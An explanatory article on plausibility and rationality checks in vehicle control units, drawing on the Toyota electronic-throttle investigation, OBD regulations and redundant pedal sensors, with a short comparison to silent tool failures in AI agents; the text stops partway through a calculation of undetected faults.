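# Plausibility and rationality checks in vehicle electronics, and which of them carry over to AI agents that use tools

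## Why vehicle computers check their sensors

In vehicle electronics, a plausibility check tests whether a sensor reading can be right before a computer acts on it. Emissions law has a closely related test called the rationality test. Cars need these tests because a faulty sensor can keep producing values that look normal, and the computers that read the sensors, called control units, turn those values straight into commands to a throttle or other actuator. An AI agent that looks things up in a database can similarly get back a well-formed but wrong answer, and researchers have recently begun to test which checks help there. The vehicle checks are much older, and the accelerator pedal is the clearest example of why they exist.

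### From a cable to a computer

For most of the car's history, a cable or rod joined the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, the flap that lets air into the engine. The driver's foot moved the flap. More air lets the engine burn more fuel, so the flap's position largely sets the engine's power.

In model year 2002, Toyota replaced the cable between the Camry's accelerator pedal and throttle valve with an electronic throttle. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists the new parts: position sensors at the pedal and at the throttle, a motor to turn the valve, wiring, and extra circuits and software in the engine's control unit. Toyota, an interested party, credits the electronic throttle with making stability control and traction control possible. The electronic throttle also prevents an old problem with cable systems,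 in which deposits could glue the closed valve to its housing overnight. The driver then pushed harder to free it, and the car might lurch forward. In Toyota's electronic system, springs hold the resting valve slightly open, so it does not stick shut.

Electronic throttle control created a new way for a car to speed up on its own. The throttle valve now follows a number, and if the number is wrong, the valve moves to the wrong position. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, defines unintended acceleration in its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) as any degree of acceleration that the driver did not purposely cause. Drivers rarely report it, about once a year per 100,000 vehicles by NASA's count, but reports about Toyotas led to recalls and congressional hearings. In March 2010, NHTSA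 asked NASA to look for a cause in the electronics.

NASA's engineers had the drawings, the source code and six cars bought from owners who had complained. They found no electronic cause of the large throttle openings that owners described. NHTSA attributed the events to floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. The Toyota case is therefore poor evidence that bad sensor readings were causing crashes, but NASA's investigation is still one of the most useful public sources on the subject because it had to work out in detail how a wrong reading could pass the checks.

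### One reading on its way to the throttle

In a mid-2000s Camry, two sensors in the accelerator pedal assembly convert the pedal's angle into two voltages. Both rise as the pedal goes down, with the second starting 0.8 volts above the first. Wires carry them to the engine's control unit, where a converter turns each voltage into a number. A serial link passes the numbers to the main processor, where software calculates how far they are from the value it has learned for a released pedal and uses the difference to set a desired throttle angle. The processor then drives the throttle motor with pulses of current, and the motor turns the valve against two springs. Two more sensors report the valve's position so that the software can correct it. If the motor loses power, the springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees from closed, which is slightly more open than at idle.

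Idle control, cruise control, gear shifting and stability control send throttle commands, as the pedal does, but the software limits each of them more tightly than the pedal. On the 2005 model, idle control could open the throttle by at most 15 degrees, cruise control could not accelerate the car by more than 0.06 g, and stability control could only close the valve. Only the pedal could command the full 84 degrees. In this system, a wrong reading is therefore worst when it comes from the pedal. Because a driver may really want full throttle, nothing downstream caps a pedal reading merely for being large.

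Some sensor faults are easy to detect because they show in the signal itself. If a pedal sensor's wire breaks or shorts to ground, the voltage falls to the bottom of the scale, below anything a working sensor produces. A short to the supply pushes the voltage to the top, and a loose contact makes the signal chatter. The 2002 Camry had a single trouble code (a stored number that identifies a fault for the workshop) for all of these. From 2003, Toyota used separate codes for a chattering signal, a voltage that is too low and a voltage that is too high. A range check, which tests whether a reading lies within the limits a working sensor can produce, catches a broken wire at once.

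Other faults are harder to detect because they produce wrong readings that lie within the normal range and so pass a range check. These are called in-range faults. Sensors drift with age and temperature, so the same pedal angle gives a slightly different voltage each year. Toyota's software compensates by relearning the pedal's released position, but any routine that can learn a new zero can in principle learn a wrong one. A stuck sensor keeps reporting a value that was correct for an earlier pedal position. In cars where one control unit gets its readings from another over a network, a message can also go stale, which means that the sender stops updating and the receiver keeps using the last value it got.

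A partial short circuit can also produce a wrong reading that stays within range. NASA engineers took apart a defective pedal assembly from one of the complaint vehicles and found tin whiskers, hair-thin filaments of metal that grow out of tin-plated surfaces. One whisker had bridged the two pedal signals. It was a poor conductor, so it made a resistive connection that pulled the two voltages towards each other without sending either out of range. In tests, a short of this kind within a narrow range of resistance could disrupt the mode that limits engine power after a pedal fault, once the driver had switched the ignition off and on again. Under certain conditions, it also affected the warning lamp and the storing of a trouble code.

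The whisker alone did not open the throttle wide. That would take a second electrical fault, with resistances in a precise range, in exactly the right circuit and at the right time, so that the two voltages together looked like a pressed pedal. NASA concluded that such a pair of faults would bypass every fail-safe feature in the system, because the control unit would treat the voltages as a valid command. No complaint vehicle that NASA examined had both faults, and NHTSA called the combination a theoretical possibility, though one of the two faults had already been found in a real car.

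A software error can make the computer send the wrong command even when every sensor is right. NASA postulated a malfunction in which the main processor opens the throttle without a command while still managing fuel, ignition and communication with the second processor correctly, so nothing appears wrong. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a failure and did not find one. Tests of the pedal sensors could not catch such an error, so engine control units also contain checks on the computer itself.

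### Emissions law and functional safety

Two groups of engineers have written most of the rules for such checks, and they were worried about different things.

On-board diagnostics (OBD) exists to keep exhaust clean. A car with faulty sensors may drive well enough and pollute for years, so the law requires the engine's computer to detect and report faults that raise emissions. According to Transport Policy's *US: On Board Diagnostics*, the system stores a "pending" code and a snapshot of engine data when it first detects a malfunction. It turns on the dashboard lamp only if it detects the malfunction again; otherwise it erases the pending code. For heavy-duty engines from 2013 on, a monitor needs to run on only one trip in ten. Manufacturers may switch monitoring off when the engine starts below 20°F (about −7°C) or at more than 8,000 feet above sea level. California even allows the sale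 of cars with known gaps in their diagnostics if the manufacturer has made a good-faith effort, though it charges a fine of $25 or $50 for each gap from the third on.

Functional safety is the discipline of preventing harm from electronics that malfunction, so its checks have to act fast enough to prevent an accident. The US federal standard for accelerator controls, which dates from the days of cables, gives the throttle of an ordinary car one second to return to idle. A pedal check that waited for a second detection on a later trip might help the workshop, but it would be too late to prevent an accident. The check has to run whenever the engine runs, and when it detects a fault, the control unit has to act on the engine before it turns on the warning lamp.

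In practice, on-board diagnostics (OBD) and functional safety share parts. The Camry's sensor tests store OBD-style trouble codes, and the same codes switch the engine into a "limp-home" mode with a restricted throttle. But the two traditions judge a test by different standards. For OBD, a false alarm sends an owner to the garage for nothing, and a missed fault means dirtier air. In functional safety, a missed fault may kill someone, but a false alarm that cuts a car's power in fast traffic is also dangerous. NASA makes this point about the Camry, whose designers had to weigh unwanted acceleration against leaving the driver stranded.

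Carmakers introduced on-board diagnostics (OBD) before California required them. Volkswagen introduced an on-board computer that a workshop could scan in 1969, Datsun followed with simple diagnostics on the 280Z in 1975, and General Motors had its own factory test interface by 1980. California's first requirements date from 1988 and applied to all vehicles from model year 1991, but they covered only a few components and set no particular level of emissions at which the system had to report a fault. The second generation, OBD II, corrected both shortcomings. It was introduced in stages from 1994 and became compulsory for new gasoline cars in 1996. The federal Environmental Protection Agency required diagnostics on light vehicles from model year 1994 and later on heavy ones.

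Carmakers first developed safety monitoring for electronic throttles internally. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineering blog and so a source to treat with some caution, Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their engine monitoring methods, found them nearly the same, and agreed on a common standard called E-Gas ("Gas" is German for accelerator). It has three levels, in which separate software limits the engine's torque and further checks monitor the computer. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, date its use in drive-by-wire systems to the 1990s.

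The general standard for functional safety in road vehicles, ISO 26262, came much later. It appeared in November 2011, ten months after NASA finished its report, and adapts an older industrial standard, IEC 61508, to cars. The first edition covered hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in passenger cars, but not how well those systems perform when they work (ISO, 2011). It also exempted systems already on sale or in development. A second edition replaced it in 2018. Carmakers had therefore been selling electronic throttles for well over a decade before there was an automotive standard for judging their safety, and the E-Gas partners in effect wrote down what they already did.

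Applying ISO 26262 takes a lot of work. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019) covers only the standard's early concept phase and only hybrid cars with gasoline engines. Its analysis of what could follow from a faulty throttle signal produced 8 safety goals for the vehicle and 260 safety requirements.

### Rationality and plausibility

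In OBD, a rationality test checks an in-range reading against other available information. For example, if a coolant sensor reads hot after the car has been parked overnight in frost, the reading is in range but cannot be right. Transport Policy lists circuit, out-of-range and rationality faults separately for this sensor.

Functional safety uses a wider term, "plausibility check", for any test of whether a value is believable given other values, limits or a model of the system. This covers every rationality test, as well as range checks, which are not rationality tests in OBD terminology. The racing rules of Formula SAE, a competition for engineering students, have a section headed "Plausibility Checks" in their chapter *Electronic Throttle Control*.

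Manuals and papers use "plausibility" and "rationality" less consistently than the definitions suggest. Toyota's list of trouble codes uses "rationality" for a wrong voltage difference between the two pedal sensors, which a safety engineer would call a plausibility fault, and a neighbouring code uses "correlation" for a short between the same two signals. Safety and emissions engineers also borrow from each other. *Application of automotive safety design methodologies* (Kmieć, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applies design methods from safety work to emission controls for Euro 7, then the upcoming European exhaust standard. The safest way to interpret either word is to look at what the test compares.

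### The same fault in an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a search service or a database, and acting on what they return. Ordinary program code around the model, called the harness, passes the calls and results back and forth. Tools fail in much the same ways as the pedal. A service that times out returns an error, like a snapped wire. But Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, also describes a cache that returns an old value, correctly typed but wrong, like the stale message. A silent tool fault makes a tool return a result that is well formed and looks successful but is wrong. In an example from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The catalogue's documentation has the name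 of one filter slightly wrong, so the catalogue ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. It returns a number that is too high, along with status code 200, the web's signal for success. The researchers tried plausible mistakes of this general kind on 15 public research databases and similar services, and 11 of them accepted at least one without returning an error. The worst count was 691 times too large. As with a pedal voltage in the normal range, inspecting the reply alone cannot reveal the problem, so Dip and colleagues had to send the database further queries and compare the answers.

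## Tests on a single input: range, message and rationality checks

Before a control unit acts on a sensor reading, it can check the sensor's circuit and the range of the signal, check the message if the reading arrived over the vehicle's network, and run a rationality test to see whether the reading is plausible. Circuit and range checks take little computation and can run all the time, but they miss every fault that leaves the signal in range. A rationality test can catch those faults, though only under certain driving conditions and with some risk of a false alarm.

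### Circuit and range checks

A circuit continuity check tests whether the electrical path through the sensor is intact. It usually relies on the same voltage as the range check. A resistor at the control unit's input pulls the voltage to one end of the scale when nothing else sets it, so a broken wire produces a reading at that end. Designers keep a working sensor's output away from both ends of the scale. For example, a pedal sensor with a 5-volt supply might give 0.5 volts with the pedal released and 4.5 volts with it on the floor. The software can then treat anything below 0.2 volts as a broken wire or a short to ground, and anything above 4.8 volts as a short to the supply. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 volts leaves room for ageing and differences between individual sensors.

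These checks work the same way whatever the driver and engine are doing, so they need no special conditions. California's diagnostics rule (California Code of Regulations, title 13, section 1968.2) strictly defines "continuously" for them. In the legal publisher Justia's copy, current to September 2024, monitoring is continuous if it is always enabled and samples the signal at least twice a second. If the control unit reads the sensor less often, it may check the signal at each reading instead. A 2005 draft from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the rule, allowed no exception to "always enabled", but the later text lets the agency's Executive Officer approve one.

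Corrosion in a connector can cause an in-range fault. Many coolant temperature sensors are thermistors, resistors whose resistance falls as they warm up. A common type has about 2,500 ohms at 20°C and 320 ohms at 80°C, and the control unit calculates the temperature from the resistance. If corrosion adds 1,000 ohms, the control unit calculates about 37°C for an engine that is really at 80°C. Both are normal coolant temperatures, so the reading passes the range check. The error is smaller at low temperatures. At 0°C the thermistor has nearly 6,000 ohms, and the extra 1,000 ohms shift the reading by only 3 or 4°C.

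Engineers often add a limit on how fast a reading may change. Coolant cannot warm by 30°C in one second, so a jump of that size points to a loose contact. A pedal is harder to test this way because its reading can change quickly when a driver stamps on it. A rate limit also cannot catch a sensor that drifts slowly or one that is stuck at a single value.

### Checks on messages between control units

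In many cars, one control unit reads a sensor and another uses the value. The value passes through the sender's memory and communication software, a network cable, perhaps a gateway between two networks, and the receiver's software. The most common vehicle network, CAN (Controller Area Network), adds a checksum to every message, but that checksum covers only the trip along the cable. If a gateway corrupts a value in its memory, it sends the value on with a new, valid CAN checksum. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises control-unit software, therefore specifies end-to-end protection, which combines a checksum, a counter, a sender identity and a timeout. The sender adds this protection before the value enters the communication software, and the receiver checks it just before using the value.

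The checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from all the bits of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. An 8-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so a completely scrambled message would still pass about one time in 256. AUTOSAR has variants with longer checksums for longer messages.

The counter goes up by one with each message. In AUTOSAR's Profile 1, it runs from 0 to 14 and then starts again. If a number repeats, the receiver has an old message, and if numbers are missing, messages have been lost. The counter can't reveal a loss of exactly 15 messages in a row, because the next message carries the number the receiver expects. If a message is due every 10 milliseconds, such a loss means 160 milliseconds of silence, which a timeout catches. The timeout also catches a sender that fails completely, when no more messages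 arrive to be checked.

Checking sender identity guards against a message that is intact but not the one the receiver expects. The sender and receiver both store an identification number for each protected message. In several AUTOSAR profiles, the sender includes this number in the checksum calculation but doesn't transmit it. If a faulty gateway delivers a brake message where the receiver expects the pedal position, the receiver calculates the checksum with the pedal message's number, gets a result that doesn't match the transmitted checksum, and discards the message.

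These message checks do not test the value itself. The control unit with the corroded connector would send 37°C with a correct checksum, the next counter value and the right identity, and the receiver would accept it. A stale value can also get through if the software that reads the sensor hangs while the communication software keeps sending the last value with a new count. Designers can prevent this by letting only the sensor-reading task advance the counter, so that the count stops when the readings do.

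### The rationality test in law

California's rule calls the test of an in-range value a "rationality fault diagnostic". CARB's *Title 13, California Code Regulations, Section 1968.2, Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements* (2005), the draft mentioned above, defines it as checking that a signal within its normal range is accurate, judged against "all other available information". The 2024 copy has the same definition. The definition is demanding but leaves the method open, so the manufacturer can compare the signal with another sensor, a calculated value or the same sensor's reading from before the engine was switched off. For parts that receive commands, such as the throttle motor, the law has a separate "functional check" of whether the part responds properly.

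The federal definition for heavy-duty engines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR 86.010-2), is almost word for word the same but uses the shorter name "rationality check", according to the copy kept by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025). For cars, the federal government mostly adopts California's text. *Onboard diagnostics*, in the government's online edition of the Code (eCFR), requires vehicles from model year 2017 to meet California's 2013 version. From model year 2027, they must meet the version that took effect on 30 November 2022, with more time for some heavier vehicles and small manufacturers (J. J. Keller, 2026).

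That 2022 version contains the latest approved amendments to section 1968.2 listed in CARB's *OBD II Regulations and Rulemaking*, although the agency held a hearing on further changes in November 2025. California also has an "alternative" version, section 1968.2.1. Its existing text dates from October 2025, and CARB's *Proposed 15-Day Changes to Proposed Title 13 Regulation Order* would amend it.

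### Coolant temperature after a night's parking

Most rationality tests have the same three parts. The residual is the difference between the measured value and the value expected from other information. The threshold is the largest residual the software accepts. The enabling conditions are the circumstances in which the expected value is good enough for the comparison to be meaningful. California's rule makes much the same division when it defines which control unit has "primary control" over a monitor. Justia's copy of the rule lists determining whether enabling conditions are satisfied, calculating the statistic to compare with a fault threshold, and making or processing the pass or fail decision. Processing includes debouncing, which means accepting a result only after it has persisted for a while.

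A coolant sensor is a good first example because a parked car provides a free reference. Once the engine has been off for long enough, coolant, intake air and outside air are all at nearly the same temperature, and many cars have a sensor for each. The residual can then be

r = coolant reading − (intake air reading + outside air reading) / 2

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because manufacturers choose their own limits. The test runs just after the driver switches on, provided the engine has been off for at least eight hours and the two air sensors agree to within 5°C. It reports a fault if the residual r is above 15°C or below −15°C. If the intake air sensor reads −4°C and the outside air sensor reads −6°C, the expected coolant temperature is −5°C. A coolant reading of −3°C then gives a residual of 2°C and passes. A reading of 35°C is well within range, but it gives a residual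 of 40°C and fails.

The parking time matters because engines cool slowly. For a different monitor, which checks the strategy for reducing emissions after a cold start, California counts a start as cold after six hours if the coolant is no more than 15°C warmer than the outside air. An engine could meet that definition and still be exactly at the threshold in this example. Waiting eight hours brings the temperatures closer together, but then the test never runs in a car whose owner drives it every few hours.

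To see what the threshold does, suppose that healthy cars have residuals with a mean of 2°C, because a little engine heat remains, and a standard deviation of 4°C in a normal distribution. Suppose also that a faulty sensor reads 18°C too high, which moves the mean to 20°C. The error rates then follow from the normal distribution:

| Threshold | False alarms per million cold starts with a healthy sensor | Share of tests that miss the faulty sensor |
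|---|---|---|
| ±10°C | about 24,000 | 0.6% |
| ±15°C | about 590 | 11% |
| ±20°C | about 3 | 50% |

With a million cars on the road and one cold start a day, the middle threshold would produce about 590 false alarms a day. The widest would almost eliminate them but would miss this fault half the time. Repeating the test reduces both false alarms and missed faults if the errors are random, which is one reason the law usually requires a second detection before the warning lamp comes on.

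Some errors are systematic, though. Drivers in cold countries use electric block heaters to keep the engine warm overnight. The coolant is then 40°C warmer than the air, and the test fails every morning until spring even though the sensor is right. Widening the threshold enough to allow for this would make the test nearly useless. Adding another enabling condition works better. For example, the software can discard the result if the coolant temperature drops when the engine starts, as it does when cold coolant from the radiator hoses mixes with the warm coolant in the block.

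Every extra condition also makes the test run less often, and a manufacturer could avoid false alarms by requiring conditions that rarely occur. To limit this, California sets a minimum ratio for certain monitors, calculated as the number of times the monitor has had the chance to detect a fault divided by a standardised count of drives. CARB's *Proposed Regulation Order, OBD II Regulation* (2021) gives the minimum as 0.336 for the catalyst, the oxygen sensors and several other systems, and 0.260 for some monitors that depend on a cold start. For temperature-sensor rationality tests on plug-in hybrids, a drive counts only if, among other criteria, the car has been inactive for at least six hours beforehand and the coolant starts between 4.4 and 35°C. These criteria also depend on sensors, so a broken sensor could distort the count. From model year 2021, the system must therefore stop counting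 within ten seconds of detecting a fault in a component used to check the criteria.

For misfire, when fuel in a cylinder fails to burn, regulators choose the thresholds and conditions themselves. The manufacturer calculates the percentage of misfires that would push emissions over a legal limit (1.5 times the standard for older emission categories) and uses it as the threshold. If that percentage is below 1%, the manufacturer may use 1%. It may also ask to switch the monitor off where misfire is hard to distinguish from something else, for instance on rough roads, which disturb the engine's rotation, or during gear changes with a manual gearbox. CARB approves this only as far as needed to avoid false detection, and generally refuses it for something as common as the air conditioning switching on and off.

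Diagnostics are a real burden for carmakers, although carmakers also have an obvious interest in looser rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), their US trade association, told CARB that diagnostics need as much computing power as controlling the engine, transmission, fuel and emission systems. It also complained of warning lamps that come on too early or without a fault.

### Readings that are too high and readings that are too low

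Under California's rules for input components, manufacturers should, where feasible, use "two-sided" diagnostics, which detect both wrongly high and wrongly low readings. The coolant example uses a limit on each side of zero, but it can still miss faults. A sensor stuck at 20°C passes the cold test on any mild morning, and the corroded connector passes on a freezing morning because its error at that temperature is only 3 or 4°C.

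The control unit can catch both faults by testing again when the engine should be warm. As a rough guide, California's definition of a warm-up cycle requires the coolant in a gasoline car to rise by at least 22.2°C after the start and reach at least 71.1°C. If the engine has run under load for 20 minutes and the reading is still 20°C or 37°C, something is wrong, but not necessarily the sensor. A thermostat that is stuck open keeps the engine cold by sending coolant through the radiator all the time, and the sensor's reading is then correct. The residual shows only that the reading and the expectation disagree, so finding out which of them is wrong takes further evidence.

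A coolant reading that is wrong in either direction can also switch off other tests. Manufacturers may suspend misfire monitoring while the coolant is below −6.7°C, and after a start that cold they may keep it off until the coolant passes 21.1°C. A sensor stuck at −10°C could therefore permanently disable misfire monitoring. A sensor stuck at 90°C similarly disables the cold-start monitor, because the coolant never appears to be within 15°C of the outside air. In both cases the car would report no faults in the systems it had stopped testing.

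Rationality faults get separate trouble codes where feasible, because the mechanic has to check for different causes. After an out-of-range code, the mechanic looks for a broken wire, a short or a dead sensor. The wiring may be perfect when a rationality code is set, so the mechanic has to consider drift, a bad connector, the thermostat and the other sensors in the comparison. If one code covered every fault, as it did for the 2002 Camry's pedal, a mechanic who measured a normal voltage might well conclude that the fault had gone away.

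### Measured air flow against calculated air flow

A parked car is an easy case, because nothing is happening in it. To test a sensor while the engine runs, the control unit needs a model of the engine. Many engines have an air flow meter in the intake duct and a pressure sensor in the intake manifold, the chamber that feeds the cylinders. The pressure sensor allows a second estimate of the air flow. In a four-stroke engine each cylinder fills once every two revolutions, so the engine as a whole draws in its displacement N / 120 times a second at N revolutions per minute. By the gas law, the expected mass flow is

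expected air flow = η × (p × V) / (R × T) × N / 120

where p is the manifold pressure, V the displacement, T the air temperature in kelvin and R the gas constant for air, 287 joules per kilogram and kelvin. The factor η, called volumetric efficiency, is the fraction of the theoretical filling that the cylinders actually achieve. Engineers measure it on a test bench and store it in a table.

For a 2-litre engine at 2,400 revolutions per minute with a manifold pressure of 50 kilopascals, air at 27°C (300 kelvin) and an η of 0.85, the formula gives 19.7 grams of air per second. If the air flow meter reads 14.0 grams per second, the residual, as a fraction of the expected value, is (14.0 − 19.7) / 19.7, or −29%. With a threshold of ±20%, the test fails. A range check would pass the same reading, because a working meter would read 14.0 grams per second at a lighter load.

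The 20% has to cover the errors of everything in the formula. If the pressure sensor is typically off by 2%, the temperature by 1%, the air flow meter by 3% and the stored η by 5%, and these errors are independent, they combine to about 6.2%. A threshold of 20% is then 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and a healthy engine would still exceed it about once in 730 samples, or every six minutes at two samples a second. With debouncing, the software reports a fault only after several violations in a row. If it requires ten, independent errors will almost never trigger a report.

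The error in η, however, hardly changes from one sample to the next. Carbon deposits or a worn camshaft alter how the cylinders fill, and the calculation then stays wrong for months. Debouncing doesn't filter out a persistent error, so the threshold has to be wide enough to allow for it. As a result, an air flow meter that reads 15% low will usually pass.

The formula also assumes a steady engine, so this test needs more enabling conditions than the coolant test. When the driver opens the throttle suddenly, air rushes past the meter to fill the manifold before it reaches the cylinders. If the pressure in a 3-litre manifold rises from 40 to 90 kilopascals in 0.2 seconds, the manifold takes in an extra 1.7 grams of air, and the meter correctly reads almost 9 grams per second more than the engine consumes. Exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some exhaust back into the intake, causes an error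 in the other direction, because that gas raises the manifold pressure without passing through the meter. The test might therefore run only with a nearly constant throttle, a warm engine, recirculation off and an engine speed between, say, 1,500 and 4,000 revolutions per minute.

A residual of −29% can mean that the air flow meter reads low, that the pressure sensor reads high, or that air is entering through a cracked hose behind the meter, in which case both sensors are right. The engine's fuel control can help narrow down the cause. If the software calculates the fuel from the meter's reading and that reading is lower than the actual air flow into the engine, it injects too little fuel. The oxygen sensor in the exhaust then detects too much leftover oxygen, and the software adds fuel to compensate, a correction called fuel trim. If the pressure sensor is at fault, the fuel was right to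 begin with and the trim stays near zero. A large positive trim therefore rules out the pressure sensor as the cause, but it does not distinguish a bad meter from a cracked hose.

### When there is nothing to compare with

These tests work because the readings are physically related. Parked metal cools to the temperature of the air, and an engine at a given speed and manifold pressure draws in a predictable amount of air. A belt or chain joins the camshaft to the crankshaft, and California's component rules require a check that the two remain aligned. The federal version requires this check only on engines with variable valve timing.

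No other quantity measured in the car reliably shows where the accelerator pedal should be, because its position depends on what the driver wants. Throttle angle, air flow and engine speed all follow the pedal reading, so they agree with it even when it is wrong. Hard braking suggests that a full-power reading is wrong, since few people brake hard while asking for full power, but this check doesn't help when the driver's foot is off the brake.

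Some regulations allow rationality checks to be waived. Regulation (EU) No 44/2014, which covers diagnostics on two- and three-wheelers and similar light vehicles, lists the devices to monitor and the faults to look for. For accelerator and throttle position sensors, the list includes circuit rationality, but a note waives that test if the vehicle has only one such sensor. Older US rules for cars had a more general exception. They required rationality checks on the computer's inputs, but according to J. J. Keller's copy, the Environmental Protection Agency could waive a check if the manufacturer showed that it was not feasible.

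The European waiver is realistic for the pedal but generous for the throttle, because the air flow calculation allows at least a rough test of a single throttle sensor. If a single pedal sensor reads half throttle when nobody is pressing the pedal, it still passes the range and message checks. Better software would not catch the fault, because the control unit has no other measurement of the pedal. The manufacturer has to fit a second sensor.

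## Comparing two sensors that measure the same thing

A second pedal sensor lets the control unit check the first. Both sensors follow the same pedal, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are probably right, unless a fault has moved both readings together. Designers therefore design the two sensors to output different voltages for the same pedal position, so that a fault affecting both is unlikely to leave them agreeing on the pedal's position.

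### Converting, comparing and timing

Two sensors with different voltage scales need a common unit before the software can compare them. The usual one is pedal travel, from 0% with the pedal released to 100% with the pedal on the floor. Suppose that sensor A rises from 0.5 to 4.5 volts over the full travel and sensor B from 0.25 to 2.25 volts. The software then calculates

travel A = (voltage A − 0.5) / 4

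travel B = (voltage B − 0.25) / 2

With the pedal a quarter of the way down, sensor A gives 1.5 volts and sensor B gives 0.75 volts, and both convert to 25%. If a bad connection raises B to 1.0 volt, its reading becomes 37.5%, and the two readings differ by 12.5 percentage points.

Healthy sensors also differ a little. Their tracks and magnets vary from one unit to the next, and the software may not read both at the same instant. If a driver floors the pedal in a tenth of a second and the software reads the sensors 5 milliseconds apart, the readings differ by about 5 percent of the pedal's travel although nothing is wrong. The check should therefore report a fault only when the difference stays above a set tolerance for a minimum time.

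Carmakers rarely publish how far two sensors may disagree, or for how long, but the Formula SAE rules for student racing cars include such limits. They require at least two electrically separate sensors on the accelerator pedal. If the readings differ by more than 10% of pedal travel for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must immediately cut power to the electronic throttle. The same limits apply to the two sensors on the throttle valve. A simple program might read the sensors every 10 milliseconds, start a timer at the first excessive difference and reset it when the readings agree again. A loose contact that opens and closes every 50 milliseconds would keep resetting that timer, so some designs reduce the timer's value gradually instead of resetting it to zero.

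The Camry's two pedal signals have the same slope, so its software can compare their voltages directly. According to NASA, the first signal controls the throttle and the second only checks it. The second should be 0.8 volts higher than the first, and the software accepts a difference of 0.4 to 1.2 volts. If the difference stays outside that range for half a second, the software sets a trouble code. The first signal is normally 0.8 volts with the pedal released and commands full throttle at 3.0 volts, so the 0.4-volt tolerance is about 18% of the span the driver uses.

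Both Camry limits are looser than the racing ones. A car accelerating at 3 metres per second squared gains about 1 km/h in 100 milliseconds and more than 5 km/h in half a second. However, a student team loses only a race if there is a false alarm.

### Why the two signals must differ

Two identical sensors are the simplest pair, but comparing them doesn't reveal a short circuit between their signal wires. Both wires already carry the same voltage, so joining them changes neither reading. The software is then comparing a signal with itself. If a later fault pulls the joined wires up to 3.5 volts, both readings rise together and the comparison still passes.

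The table shows how a zero-resistance short between the two signals affects four possible sensor pairs at a quarter of pedal travel. The voltages are illustrative. Both sensors in a pair have the same internal resistance, so the shorted signals settle halfway between their original voltages.

| Pair | Healthy voltages at 25% travel | Readings after the short | Readings if a second fault pulls both to 3.5 V |
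|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: both 0.5 to 4.5 V | 1.5 and 1.5 V | 25% and 25% | 75% and 75% |
| Offset: 0.5 to 3.5 V and 1.3 to 4.3 V | 1.25 and 2.05 V | 38% and 12% | 100% and 73% |
| Half slope: 0.5 to 4.5 V and 0.25 to 2.25 V | 1.5 and 0.75 V | 16% and 44% | 75% and 163% |
| Mirrored: 0.5 to 4.5 V and 4.5 to 0.5 V | 1.5 and 3.5 V | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the offset and half-slope pairs expose the short immediately. With the half-slope pair, the disagreement also grows by 25 points for every volt on the joined wires, so only a small false command can pass the check. When the pedal is released, the short produces a difference of only 9 points, which is within the tolerance, but neither reading is above 7%.

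A short between the two signal wires defeats the check on a mirrored pair, in which one signal falls as the other rises. The short puts both wires at 2.5 volts, where both sensors indicate half throttle, so the comparison finds no disagreement. The Formula SAE rules require the signals to have different slopes or offsets and allow mirrored signals only in a pedal from a production car.

Real shorts often have some resistance, and then the two voltages move towards each other without meeting. For two signals with a 0.8-volt offset, a simple circuit calculation gives

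difference = 0.8 V × R / (R + r)

where R is the resistance of the short and r is the combined internal resistance of the two sensors. When R equals r, the difference is 0.4 volts, the edge of the Camry's accepted band. Any short with a higher resistance than that leaves the pair looking healthy. A sensor with a strong output, meaning a low internal resistance, can therefore hide a fairly good short, because it holds its voltage in spite of the connection.

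Separate wiring also matters. In the Camry, each pedal sensor has its own supply and return wires, so a single bad supply connection disturbs only one signal. The two throttle sensors share one supply wire and one return wire. When NASA added 30 to 40 ohms to the shared supply wire, both throttle signals fell, and the software opened the valve about 3 degrees to compensate and stored no fault code.

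### What a third sensor adds

Suppose one sensor indicates 20% and the other 80%. The difference shows that something is wrong, but not whether the driver wants to cruise gently or accelerate hard. Averaging the two would give 50%, which is wrong whichever sensor is correct.

When two sensors disagree, another check sometimes identifies the faulty one. If one signal is at zero volts, it has failed its range check, and the software can continue with the other. According to NHTSA, a Camry that loses one signal runs on the remaining one with a restricted throttle, and a Camry that loses both only idles. When both voltages are in range, the software can still choose the less dangerous interpretation without knowing which is right. On the Camry, if either pedal sensor indicates a released pedal, the software cuts fuel to hold the engine to 2,500 revolutions per minute, however far open the throttle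 is.

A third sensor allows a vote. With readings of 20%, 21% and 80%, the software can take the middle value, 21%. The average would be about 40%, and a larger error in one sensor would shift it further. Formula SAE permits this kind of vote. If a car has three pedal sensors and one fails, the team may use any two that agree within 10% of pedal travel.

Voting among three sensors keeps the car driving normally after a first fault, but the remaining two can then only detect a disagreement, not resolve it. Two sensors that fail in the same way will also outvote the good one. A car can slow down safely when its pedal sensors disagree, so a third sensor adds more convenience than safety. The extra sensor is much easier to justify in an aircraft that needs its controls to stay airborne.

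### How many faults a difference check can detect

The chance of detecting a fault depends on what the fault does to the voltages. The Camry's accepted band is 0.8 volts wide. If a fault sends one signal to a random value between 0 and 5 volts while the other stays correct, the value lands inside the band 0.8 / 5, or 16%, of the time, and the check detects the other 84% of faults. The faults it misses are the small ones, with an error of at most 0.4 volts. NASA equates 0.4 volts with about 10 degrees of throttle near the released position.

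If both signals go to random and independent values, the undetected share is the area of the accepted band divided by the area of all possible voltage pairs:

(4.6² − 3.8²) / (2 × 5²) = 13.4%

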